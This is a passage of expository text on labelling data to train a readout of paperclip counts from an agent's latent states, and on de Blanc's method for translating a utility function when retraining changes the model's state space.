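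A rough signal from outside the model is enough to start finding examples to label. Suppose clips appear in 1% of the recorded images. To find 500 images with clips, people would have to check about 50,000 images chosen at random. Now suppose an engineer who knows that clips are shiny writes a crude detector that flags 5% of the images, including four fifths of those with clips. Then 16% of the flagged images contain clips, and people need to check only about 3,100. A readout trained on these labelled images can direct the search for the next batch. The detector misses the other fifth of the images with clips, perhaps because those clips lie in shadow, so people should also check some unflagged images. A scale under the bin, a counter at the gate or a vision-language model could also supply the first signal. The agent can do most of the collecting, but it cannot determine from camera images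 alone that it should collect paperclips.

### When retraining breaks an old readout

Any method that changes the encoder can also break readouts that used to work, because the same number of clips may now have a different latent state. If engineers have kept their labelled recordings, they can encode them again and fit a new readout. De Blanc, in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), proposes a way to translate the utility function without new labels when both models have a finite number of states and the same actions and sensors. The method finds a map $m(s \mid s')$ that gives each state $s$ of the old model a probability for each state $s'$ of the new one. The translated utility is then $U_{\text{new}}(s') = \sum_s m(s \mid s')\,U(s)$. The method fits this map together with a second one in the opposite direction, adjusting both until each model, working through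 the maps, predicts the other's transitions and observations as closely as possible. In de Blanc's example, an agent's goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor with four positions, and it then discovers that the corridor has five. The program matched the ends of the two corridors almost exactly and split the new middle position about evenly between the two old ones, so the goal was still to stand at the right-hand end. The search sometimes settled on worse maps, and de Blanc notes that it would take too much computation for large models, which rules out applying it directly to latent states made of hundreds of continuous numbers. And if retraining has merged a full box and an empty one into a single state, the translated utility of that state can only be an average of the utilities of the two.
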